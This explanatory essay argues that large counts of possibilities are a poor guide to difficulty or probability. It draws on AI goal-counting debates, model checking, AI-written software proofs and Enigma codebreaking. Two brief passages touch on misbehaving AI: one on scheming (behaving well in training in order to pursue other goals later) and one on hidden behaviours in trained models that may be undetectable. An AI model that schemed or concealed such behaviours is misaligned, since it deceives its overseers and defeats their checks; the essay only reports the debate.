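# When state-counting and combinatorial explosion arguments mislead in AI safety debates

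## What a state-counting argument claims and what it leaves out

A state-counting argument uses the raw number of possibilities to conclude that a task is infeasible or an outcome is probable. People who expect AI to end in disaster use such arguments in debates about AI safety, and so do people who think human-like AI is out of reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings shaped the pessimistic side of the debate, gave a one-sentence example in 2013. He wrote that a superintelligence with a random utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the system wants them) would put the galaxy to no use that humans value, because it would be "unlikely to accidentally hit on" a wish for a civilisation of sentient beings with interesting lives. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes that sentence alongside one from a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that a mature AI's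 preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

A state-counting argument commonly goes from the premise that some space has an astronomical number of members to the conclusion that a task is hopeless or an outcome is nearly certain. The number is usually that large because of combinatorial explosion, in which each added component multiplies the number of possibilities. For example, 20 on-off switches have about a million settings, 40 have about a trillion, and 80 have about 10^24.

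Some state-counting arguments infer that checking every case would take too much work. For example, an engineer might note that a program with 200 on-off options has 2^200 configurations and conclude that nobody can ever be sure they all work. This kind of inference fails when someone finds a method that checks many cases in one step. Other arguments use a count to infer a probability. Yudkowsky argues that nearly all utility functions are bad by human standards, so a random one will be bad. This kind of inference fails when the selection process favours some options over others, even if checking them all remains impossible.

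People who infer from the number of states, N, how much work a task requires seldom state their premises. They assume that any method must enumerate the states, going through them one at a time. This assumes in turn that the states are unrelated, so that nothing learned about one applies to the next. Any regularity that does carry over counts as structure, such as symmetry, which makes many cases copies of each other, or compressibility, which lets a short description stand in for a long list. People making the argument also assume that the guarantee must be exact and must cover the worst case, the hardest instance a method could meet. Someone content to know that fewer than one input in a thousand fails can sample at random, and the number of samples needed does not grow with N.

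Inferring a probability from a count of possibilities assumes that each possibility has equal weight. A rule that assigns a weight to each set of possibilities is called a measure, and counting is only one of many. Gyges traces the mistake of relying on counting to creationist arguments about proteins, which put the odds of finding a working one at figures such as one in 10^77. Those figures describe a single draw from scratch, whereas evolution modifies existing proteins and keeps what works. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other takes few changes.

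People can make the same mistake with a correct theorem. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. As Gyges points out, this would be a concern for a programmer only if problems were drawn at random from all possible problems and did not resemble one another.

### When someone has proved the task hard

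A careful defender of the inference from a large N to a large amount of work can also cite complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require. Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is fast to check. Basu and Sabin (2026) illustrate this with Sudoku in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Filling in the grid can be painstaking, but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

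In verification, an engineer usually wants to know whether a system behaves properly on every input. A "no" answer is fast to check, given an input on which the system fails. Questions of this form make up the class coNP. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

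The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them. The enumeration premise looks close to true here, and a general appeal to "structure" doesn't refute it.

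An NP-hardness result concerns a whole family of instances. It means that, unless P equals NP, no single method solves every instance quickly. This can be true even if hard instances are rare, so the instances a method typically meets may be easy. Fortnow points out that P could differ from NP while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

Even beliefs about the worst case can turn out to be wrong. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any of the 2^n ways to assign true or false to n variables satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, and researchers derived many other hardness results from it. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running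 time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The new algorithm has brought no practical gain so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it remains an exhaustive search until inputs reach about 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. It also does not improve on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, whose running time still grows roughly as 2^n. A growth rate, whether discouraging or encouraging, therefore does not determine how much computation a particular instance needs.

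### A sorting network with 16 inputs

Sorting networks illustrate all of this with numbers that are easy to follow. A comparator takes values from two input wires and sends the smaller to the top output wire and the larger to the bottom one. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts every possible input into order. Suppose an engineer has a candidate network with 16 inputs and wants to be certain that it sorts every input.

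Sixteen different items can arrive in 16! orders, about 2.1 x 10^13, so testing a sorting network on all of them would take 242 days at a million tests a second. The engineer doesn't need to test them all, because by the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s correctly sorts every sequence of numbers. For 16 inputs there are 2^16 = 65,536 sequences of 0s and 1s, and testing them takes less than a tenth of a second. Parberry, in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*, reduces the number of tests for n inputs to 2^n − n − 1, or 65,519 for 16 inputs, because sequences already in order need no test.

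The textbook chapter *Sorting Networks* gives the proof, which relies on the fact that a comparator's behaviour depends only on which of its two inputs is larger. If we relabel all the network's inputs by a rule that never reverses their order, each comparator routes the relabelled values just as it routed the originals, and by induction so does the whole network.

A faulty network might turn 9, 5, 2, 6 into 2, 6, 5, 9, with the 6 wrongly ahead of the 5. If we relabel every number up to 5 as 0 and every larger number as 1, the input becomes 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, which is out of order. Any failure on ordinary numbers can be turned into a failure on 0s and 1s in this way, so a network that sorts every string of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of numbers. The 65,536 tests on 0s and 1s therefore cover all the possible orderings, and each test replaces about 319 million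 on average.

The number of tests is still exponential. With 64 inputs there are about 1.8 x 10^19 bit-strings, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 585,000 years. The engineer cannot skip any unsorted bit-string and still guarantee that the network works, because for each one there is a network that sorts all the others and fails only on it. Random sampling would almost certainly miss such a fault.

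The general problem of checking whether a network sorts every input is coNP-complete. Parberry proves this even for networks nearly as shallow as possible, which a manufacturer would want because they run fastest. The proof takes an instance of an NP-complete logic problem and builds a network that sorts every input except those that encode a solution to that instance. The network is therefore correct exactly when the instance has no solution, so a fast method for checking networks could also be used to solve the logic problem quickly.

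Those networks were designed to be hard to check. The networks people use are built recursively, and the textbook chapter proves a construction of this sort correct for all sizes. The proof checks four cases for the basic building block, a single layer of comparators, and the rest follows by induction on smaller networks. A network built this way for 1,024 items has 2^1024 possible bit-string inputs, and nobody has to run any of them. The coNP-completeness result applies to a checker who must handle any network, while an engineer who designs a network and its proof together has a much easier job.

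### Indifference and Bertrand's chords

Inferring a probability from a count usually relies on the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability. This works well for a die, whose six faces are equally likely to come up. But in the nineteenth century, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found a simple question to which the principle gives three different answers.

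An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circumference. If a chord of the circle is drawn at random, how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

One way to draw the chord is to pick two random points on the circumference and join them. With the triangle turned so that one corner sits on the first point, the chord is longer than a side only if the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3. A second way is to pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2. A third way is to pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if the midpoint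 falls inside a circle with the same center and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct, but each spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities. "At random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

The same problem affects claims about the goals of future AI systems. People could count utility functions, the computer programs that encode them, or the settings of a neural network's weights. Spreading probability evenly over one of these spreads it unevenly over the others, so the share of friendly goals depends on which one is counted. Real systems come from training, which does not sample evenly from any of the three.

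Defenders of the argument grant that no measure is privileged, but reply that friendly goals take up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure that does not have a lot of specific information about humans built into it. On this view, the count indicates how much of that information training has to supply. This is a better and more modest argument than the one-sentence versions.

Appealing to "almost any measure" still leaves the argument largely incomplete, because that phrase counts measures and so needs its own weighting. An outcome's tiny share of the space is also a poor guide to whether a selective process will produce it. Presumably only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would build a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among the clever animals that evolution has produced.

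Nobody knows how hard it is to devise a training process that yields harmless goals as dependably as evolution yields legs. This uncertainty is also a problem for optimists who conclude from Bertrand's paradox that AI goals will probably turn out fine. Like the pessimists, they assign a probability without specifying how the goals are drawn. Gyges argues that the draw is far from random, because training data come overwhelmingly from humans and each new system resembles its predecessors. This evidence is relevant because it concerns the process that produces the goals. People disagree about how much it shows, especially in the debate over scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later.

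Large counts seem safer when they support only a claim that something exists. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that any statement about all the minds that a trillion bits can specify has 2^trillion chances to be false. Gyges accepts this kind of argument as a way to show that a dangerous mind is possible in principle. But the size of a set alone does not show that it contains a particular kind of member, since the first 2^trillion even numbers include no odd ones.

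### Shannon's count of circuits

Some counting arguments are proofs. The best known in computer science goes back to Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit, and a circuit computes it with gates such as AND, OR and NOT. *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) gives the modern form of the result, which is that almost all Boolean functions on n bits need circuits of roughly 2^n/n gates or more.

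A Boolean function of n = 20 bits has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs and can return 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. In a circuit with 30,000 gates, each gate has one of three types and takes up to two inputs from 30,022 places (the gates, the 20 input bits and two constants). Describing the circuit takes about 31.3 bits per gate, or under 940,000 bits in total, so there are fewer than 2^940,000 such circuits. Each circuit computes only one function, so fewer than one function in 2^108,000 has a circuit that small.

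This count is enough to establish its conclusion, which concerns only the share of functions, with each function counted once. Better circuit design can't change the result, because the count already includes every possible circuit. Oleg Lupanov showed in 1965 that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for any function, so a typical function is about as hard as the hardest.

People rarely want a typical function, though. Specifying one on 20 bits generally takes a table of about a million entries. The functions people want are ones they can describe, such as adding two numbers or checking a password, and these are a tiny and very untypical part of the space. Shannon's theorem doesn't show that any particular function is hard, and proving that has turned out to be extremely difficult. *A 4n Lower Bound on the Combinational Complexity* (Zwick, 1991) proves that certain simple functions, such as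 testing whether the number of 1s is divisible by three, need about 4n gates. For 20 bits that is about 80 gates, compared with more than 30,000 for nearly every function. *Circuit Lower Bounds*, an older set of lecture slides by Umans, gives 4.5n as the best bound then known for any problem in NP. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an OpenAI model proved the first bound that grows faster than linearly for a problem of this kind, deciding whether all the items in a list are different.

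A short description doesn't guarantee a small circuit, either. Fortnow contrasts the determinant with the permanent in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Both take a square table of numbers, multiply together one entry from each row and column, and add up the products for every possible choice of entries. The only difference is that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. For a table with 16 rows, each sum has 16! terms, the same 2.1 x 10^13 as before. Gaussian elimination finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Anthropic proved in November 2026 that circuits computing the permanent with additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

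## Circuit designs with 10^20 states that were checked completely

In the 1980s, engineers tried to verify computer chips with model checking, in which a program checks that every state a design can reach meets a specification. A specification might require that two processes never write to the same place at once, or that every request eventually gets an answer. A state is the setting of all the design's memory bits at one moment, and large designs had so many states that checking them all seemed infeasible.

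Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, founded model checking in 1981. The first model checkers stored the states and the moves between them as explicit lists. That works for small designs, but n processes with m states each can have m^n joint states, which researchers call the state explosion problem. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that many people felt the method could not work well in practice. Explicit lists had reached about 10^8 states by 1990. Checking 10^20 states at a million a second would take about three million years.

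Some theory supported the pessimistic view. The explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, unless P equals a much larger class of problems called PSPACE, which hardly anyone expects. But people who concluded that real designs were out of reach were also assuming that a checker must handle states one at a time. In the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could instead store a compact description of a whole set of states. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) used this idea in *Symbolic model checking* to handle more than 10^20 states.

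### A table of 10^19 rows in 127 nodes

McMillan's compact descriptions were binary decision diagrams, in a form that Randal Bryant published in 1986 in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*. Any set of states corresponds to a Boolean function that returns 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others. A diagram that computes the function therefore describes the set, however many members it has.

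The parity function on 64 bits returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Its table has 2^64 rows, or about 1.8 x 10^19. We could also draw the function as a tree. The first node tests the first bit and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. Each branch leads to a node that tests the second bit, and so on. This saves no space yet, because the tree has one endpoint for each row of the table.

Bryant shrinks the tree with two rules. If two nodes have identical diagrams below them, we keep one and redirect the other's incoming branches to it. If both branches from a node lead to the same node, we delete the node they came from, because the bit it tests makes no difference there.

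With three bits, the parity tree has one node for the first bit, two for the second and four for the third. Two of the third-bit nodes follow an even number of 1s (00 or 11). Everything below them is identical, so they merge. The other two follow an odd number (01 or 10) and merge for the same reason. This leaves five nodes instead of seven. With 64 bits, merging leaves one node for the first bit and two for each of the other 63, for a total of 127 decision nodes, plus two endpoints for the answers 0 and 1.

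The diagram is small because very little about the earlier bits matters later. Bryant compares a diagram to a machine that reads the bits in order and must store enough information to finish the calculation. For parity, it needs to store only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

A program can build a diagram without first building the enormous tree. It starts with tiny diagrams for single bits and combines them gate by gate. Combining two diagrams takes time at most roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. For a fixed order of reading the bits, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so the program can check whether two circuits compute the same function by comparing their diagrams.

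As with Shannon's circuits, nearly all functions on 64 bits need enormous diagrams, but circuit designers mostly want the exceptions. Even for those, the diagram's size can depend heavily on the order in which it reads the bits. Suppose the 64 bits form 32 pairs, and the function returns 1 if both bits in some pair are 1. If the diagram reads each pair together, it needs 66 nodes, counting endpoints. If it reads all the first bits before the second bits, it has to distinguish every setting of those first 32 bits, so it needs 2^33 nodes, or about 8.6 billion. Finding the best order is coNP-complete, although Bryant found that a person who understands the circuit can generally choose a good one.

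### Moving every state in a set at once

A model checker stores the design's possible moves as another diagram, which takes a pair of states and returns 1 if the design can go from the first to the second in one step. It combines this diagram with the diagram for a set of states to get a diagram for all the states one step away from the set, without examining the set's members individually.

The checker begins with the starting state. In each round it adds every state one step away from those it already has, and it stops when a round adds nothing new. The resulting set, called a fixed point, contains every state the design can reach. It is easy to detect when a round has added nothing, because the old and new diagrams are the same.

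For example, suppose a panel has 64 switches, all off at first, and each move flips exactly two of them. The specification is that the number of switches on is never odd. After one round, the set contains the starting state and the 2,016 states with two switches on. After 32 rounds, it contains all 2^63 states with an even number on, about 9.2 x 10^18 of them, and the next round adds nothing. None of these sets needs a diagram of more than about 1,200 nodes, and the final diagram is the parity diagram from before with its two answers swapped. The checker then confirms that the final set shares no state with the set of odd states, which completes the verification.

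Some designs need too many rounds. For a 64-bit counter that goes up by one at each step, each round finds only one new state. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992), the journal version of their paper, describes a way to double the number of steps covered each round, but the diagrams this requires are often impractically large.

In that version they verified simple pipelines, which are circuits that work on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. Each pipeline read two numbers from a bank of four registers, added them or took their exclusive-or (a bit-by-bit comparison), and wrote the result to a register. The main specification was that the right result always arrived in the right register, including when an instruction used the result of the one just before it.

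A pipeline with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 x 10^29 reachable states. An 8-bit pipeline for exclusive-or needed a diagram of 42,000 nodes and took about 22 minutes to verify on a workstation of the time. The number of nodes grew only in proportion to the width of the registers, because the researchers grouped the bits by position and only a few control and carry signals pass from one position to the next. The number of states was therefore a poor guide to the amount of work. Later refinements made it possible to check designs with more than 10^120 states.

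### Symmetry and other ways to skip states

Besides using diagrams, a checker can exploit symmetry. Suppose a system has 20 identical processes, each of which can be idle, waiting or working. There are 3^20 joint states, or about 3.5 billion. If every process can interact with every other in the same way, and the specification treats them all alike, the checker only has to track how many processes are idle, waiting and working, not which ones. There are 231 ways to split 20 processes among those three groups, and the checker can explore one state for each.

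This saving depends heavily on how the processes are connected, and a system with no symmetry gets no saving at all. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, notes that processes arranged in a ring give only a linear reduction. With 20 processes in a ring, rotating them makes at most 20 states equivalent, so about 174 million states remain.

Partial-order reduction applies when processes take actions that don't affect each other. Ten independent events can happen in 3,628,800 orders, all of which lead to the same final state, so a checker can often explore just one order. The method helps most with software, where processes usually run without a shared clock. But events in real programs are rarely all independent, and Donaldson notes that the reduced state space typically still grows exponentially with the number of processes.

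Engineers who mainly want to find bugs often use bounded model checking. They pick a number of steps and write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when the design can go wrong within that many steps. They then run a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas. This problem is NP-complete, but solvers have become very good at the instances engineers meet. Clarke and colleagues describe a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements, and so up to 2^9510 states, in which a solver took 69 seconds to find the shortest bug, which was 37 steps long. If the solver finds nothing, there may still be a bug that takes more steps to appear, and it is hard to work out how many steps would be enough to rule one out.

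Abstraction refinement starts by removing detail from a program. A checker might replace the program's variables with a few facts about them, such as whether a lock is held. If the simplified program has every behaviour of the original, and perhaps some extra ones, then proving that it never goes wrong proves the same for the original. If the checker finds a fault, it tests whether the original program can produce it. If not, the checker adds back enough detail to exclude the false alarm and tries again. Microsoft's SLAM project used this method to check software. The loop doesn't always end, because each refinement can produce a new false alarm.

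### Multiplication

For some ordinary circuits, such as multipliers, decision diagrams grow exponentially with the size of the input. Bryant proved in 1986 that, for any order of reading the input bits, at least one output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) nodes. *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions* (Bryant, 1991) developed such lower bounds further and also gave bounds on the trade-off between a chip's area and its speed. *On the OBDD complexity of the most significant bit of integer multiplication* (Bollig) later proved that the top bit of the product also needs an exponentially large diagram.

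For 64-bit numbers, the bound of 2^(n/8) is only 256 nodes, which would be no obstacle, but the real diagrams are much larger. Bryant found that some output bits needed more than 100,000 nodes once the numbers had more than ten bits, which was impractical at the time. The proof rules out any reading order that would keep the diagrams small at every size, but engineers learned from the experiments that they had a problem at the sizes they cared about.

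Burch and colleagues verified pipelines that could add but not multiply. They expected that adding a multiplier, or a circuit that shifts numbers by a variable distance, would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable, because too much information passes between bit positions. But multiplication is easy to compute. Bryant's theorem concerns one way of representing the function, and Burch and colleagues noted that their algorithm could use a different representation if someone found a compact one.

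### Software proofs before and after AI

Software is harder to check than hardware. A chip has a fixed number of memory bits, but a program may use an unlimited amount of memory, and most interesting questions about such programs are undecidable, which means no checker can answer them correctly for every program. Someone can still prove that a particular program is correct, just as they can prove by induction that a sorting network is correct at every size.

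People do this with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. Until recently this took an enormous amount of work. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and its proof has about 165,000. When the developers added one feature, updating the proof took about a person-year. More automatic tools rely on solvers that can be fragile, and Donaldson reports that proofs at Amazon Web Services have stopped working after small edits to seemingly unrelated code.

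AI has reduced the human effort this work takes. A proof is hard to write but easy for a machine to check, so a language model can try one argument after another while the proof assistant rejects the bad ones. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the correctness proof for one part of a compiler, with researchers guiding it but writing none of the formal proof themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. A library can have these properties and still have other bugs. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify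 123 Open Source Libraries*, the proofs came to 180 million lines. That is about a thousand times the length of the seL4 proof.

Leo de Moura, the chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, describes a smaller project in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The proof covers every possible input, and the number of possible inputs has about 2.6 billion digits.

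*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's later attempt to break the result by having an AI agent attack the code with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a malformed file could crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified, and it found a memory error in the underlying software that Lean programs need in order to run. The proof was sound for the code it covered, but it relied on that underlying software.

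The checker can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean that undermined its guarantees and advises people to run more tests before trusting AI-written Lean code.

A more common problem is deciding what to prove. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real programming tasks and used them to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its solutions that passed every test were still wrong on some input. When the researchers gave the model a correct formal specification, the share of tasks it solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of those specifications passed the researchers' audit. The others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour, so a program could satisfy them and still do the wrong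 thing.

Donaldson doubts that AI helps as much with fully automatic checking, because a language model cannot shrink a system's state space. It can help people work around fragile solvers, and it can write general proofs that avoid a search through states. De Moura acknowledges that zlib is much simpler than a database engine or a distributed system, so it is unclear how soon AI-written proofs will cover most of the software people depend on.

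Donaldson and colleagues are now trying to verify the software that runs language models for their users. This software is an appealing target because its correct behavior is unusually easy to specify. The model's next word or word fragment is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, so a proof could show that the software computes this function correctly for every input. The proof would not show that the model's answers are safe. Neural network verifiers can check some narrow properties of a network's outputs, but nobody has a comparably precise specification of a safe answer.

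## Cipher keys, where a large count protects until structure is found

Cipher designers rely on there being no shortcut through an enormous number of states, whereas engineers who verify chips look for one. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and designers assume that an attacker knows everything about the method except the key. The usual argument that the key is safe is a state-counting one. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 x 10^38, and nobody can try that many.

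Trying every key is called exhaustive search. It works if the attacker can recognise the right key, for example because every other key turns the scrambled text into gibberish.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses 56-bit keys, so there are about 7.2 x 10^16 possibilities. In the 1990s, US officials claimed that decrypting a single message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights non-profit, built a machine for less than $250,000 to prove them wrong. It tried 88 billion keys a second and won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours. The machine was slightly lucky to find the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. A complete search would have taken nine and a half days.

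At the same speed, trying all 2^128 keys would take about 1.2 x 10^20 years. A million machines, each a million times faster than EFF's, would still take about 120 million years. The decrypted contest message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

This arithmetic rules out exhaustive search, but an attacker may have a better method. In a simple substitution cipher, the key is a table that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! such tables, or about 4 x 10^26, which is more than five billion times the number of DES keys. Yet people solve these ciphers in newspapers for fun. The most common letter in the scrambled text probably stands for E, and a solver can test a guess about one letter without knowing the other 25. Modern ciphers are much harder to break because a key with even one wrong bit produces gibberish, so an attacker can't tell that a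 guess is nearly right.

### How the Enigma's plugboard dropped out

The German armed forces used a much better cipher than that, the Enigma machine, and they also trusted it partly because of a count. Its manufacturer advertised more than 15 trillion possible substitutions for each letter, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. Miller, in a paper for the US National Security Agency (NSA), quotes a German cryptographer who analysed the machine and judged a solution "so far removed from practical possibility" that the cipher was virtually unbreakable.

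When an operator pressed a key, current flowed through a plugboard and three rotors. A reflector sent it back through the rotors and the plugboard, and a lamp lit to show the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor moved one step with each key press, so the substitution kept changing. Because of the reflector, if pressing X lit Y, pressing Y with the rotors in the same position would light X, so the recipient could decipher a message by typing it into a machine with the same settings.

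The three rotors could go in six orders, and each could start in any of 26 positions, which gives 6 x 26^3 = 105,456 rotor settings. In the early 1930s the plugboard had six cables, each of which swapped two letters, and they could be connected in 100,391,791,500 ways (Kuhl, 2007, *Rejewski's Catalog*). Together, the rotors and plugboard had about 10^16 possible settings for each day. A thousand clerks trying one setting a minute would have needed about 20 million years to go through them all.

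Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish cipher bureau, broke the Enigma machine in 1932 and later explained the mathematics in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (1980). His attack exploited the German procedure for starting a message. Each day, all the operators began with the same settings from a codebook. For each message, the operator chose three letters as the starting position for the rotors and typed them twice in case radio interference garbled them. So the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

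Rejewski gives an example in which three messages from one day begin with dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. The first and fourth letters are d and v in the first message, v and p in the second, and p and f in the third, which gives the chain d, v, p, f. With about 80 messages, Rejewski could usually follow every chain until it returned to its first letter and formed a loop. On that day, the first and fourth letters formed two loops of ten letters, two of two and two of one. The second and fifth letters also formed loops, as did the third and sixth.

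The lengths of these loops depend on the rotors but not on the plugboard. Suppose the rotors produce the chain d, v, p, f when no cables are plugged in. If an operator adds a cable that swaps v and k, the chain becomes d, k, p, f, and the two letters trade places everywhere else too. The plugboard swaps letters on the way into the rotors and again on the way out, so it only renames the letters in the loops, which can't change their lengths. For any given rotor setting, all 100 billion plugboard settings therefore produce loops of the same lengths. This is a symmetry, like the one that lets a model checker treat identical processes as interchangeable.

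Rejewski therefore had only 105,456 cases to catalogue. The Polish codebreakers built a device called a cyclometer, which joined two sets of rotors and lit a lamp for every letter in a pair of loops. They used it to record the loop lengths for every rotor setting, which took more than a year. After that, finding the day's key usually took about twenty minutes. They looked up the day's loop lengths to find the rotor setting, then worked out the plugboard connections by comparing the letters in the loops with those the rotors would have produced without cables. They used other methods to find the remaining details.

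The figure of 10^16 came from multiplying the number of rotor settings by the number of plugboard settings. An attacker has to try that many combinations only if the two settings must be found together, and Rejewski had found a way to work out the rotor settings first.

The catalogue did not always narrow the search to a single rotor setting. No copy survives, so Kuhl wrote a program to recreate it and found 21,230 patterns of loop lengths. About 92% of the patterns match ten or fewer rotor settings. However, patterns that match more settings come up on more days, so if every setting was equally likely, Kuhl's figures imply that the catalogue narrowed the search to ten or fewer settings on only about 39% of days. The most common pattern matched 1,771 settings, still only about a sixtieth of the total.

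To build the catalogue, the Poles first had to know how the rotors were wired. A rotor can have any of 26! wirings, so the task would again have looked hopeless from the count alone. Rejewski wrote equations that linked the wiring to patterns in the messages. French intelligence had obtained some of the daily plugboard settings, and Rejewski guessed that operators often chose lazy message keys such as jjj. With that help, the equations left just 26 candidates for the right-hand rotor.

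### Changes that added settings and changes that added security

The Germans later settled on ten plugboard cables, which by Miller's figures allow about 1,500 times as many connections as six. The extra cables made some other Polish methods harder to use, but they would not have changed any entry in the catalogue. In November 1937, the Germans replaced the reflector with one wired differently. The number of daily settings stayed the same, but the Poles had to make the whole catalogue again. In September 1938, most German units began choosing a new starting position for each message instead of sharing one for the day. This made the catalogue useless, and it didn't rely on a larger number of settings either. The Poles switched to perforated sheets that recorded which rotor positions could produce loops of one letter, a property that also does not depend on the plugboard.

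Miller calculates that by the middle of the war, Allied codebreakers typically faced about 10^23 possible settings. Even EFF's machine would have needed about 39,000 years to try them all. Yet British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German air force's main cipher almost continuously from 1940. Ratcliff reports that German investigators repeatedly checked whether the Enigma was secure and concluded that it was. Ratcliff blames how German intelligence was organised more than any flaw in the machine, so faith in a large number was only part of the problem.

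### Hardness assumptions

The number of keys sets only an upper limit on an attacker's work, because an attacker can always succeed by trying them all but may find a faster method. A large number of keys therefore protects a message only if no attack is much faster than trying every key. Cryptographers call this a hardness assumption, and for the ciphers people use in practice, they have tested it but have not proved it.

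The large key count of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES, has held up under testing. For more than a decade, researchers trying to break its 128-bit version made little progress beyond attacks on a weakened form with seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. In 2011, *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, by Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, presented the first attack on the full cipher. The attack takes about 2^126.1 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. At EFF's speed, that would reduce the search from 1.2 x 10^20 years to about 3.3 x 10^19. Rejewski's shortcut, by comparison, reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 billion.

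A proof of security would be far more reassuring than a record of failed attacks, but extremely hard to get. An attacker who has a message and its scrambled version can quickly check whether a guessed key turns one into the other, so if P equalled NP, there would be a fast general method for finding keys. Proving that a family of such ciphers resists every fast attack would therefore also prove that P and NP are different.

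Even a proof that P and NP are different would not show that ciphers are secure, because it would concern only the worst case, and a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key.

The one-time pad is one well-known exception. Its key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. An attacker who tries every key will get every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which is real. This is secure against unlimited computing power, but it is impractical for most purposes because the two sides must first share a secret as long as everything they want to say.

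Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely over the internet, depends on structure by design. Each user has a public key and a private key, linked by a mathematical problem that should be hard to solve. In RSA, a widely used system, an attacker who found the two primes that multiply to give a published number could work out the private key. The best factoring methods are far faster than trying primes one by one, so RSA keys have to be thousands of bits long. A large enough quantum computer could factor these numbers quickly. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that public-key encryption rests on "shaky math assumptions" that AI might overturn.

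Cryptographic hardness assumptions also imply that no efficient method can find certain hidden behaviours in a trained AI model. This is the firmest basis for a counting argument about AI.

### The AI companies' findings in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the number of possible keys was the same before and after the discovery. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum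 computers.

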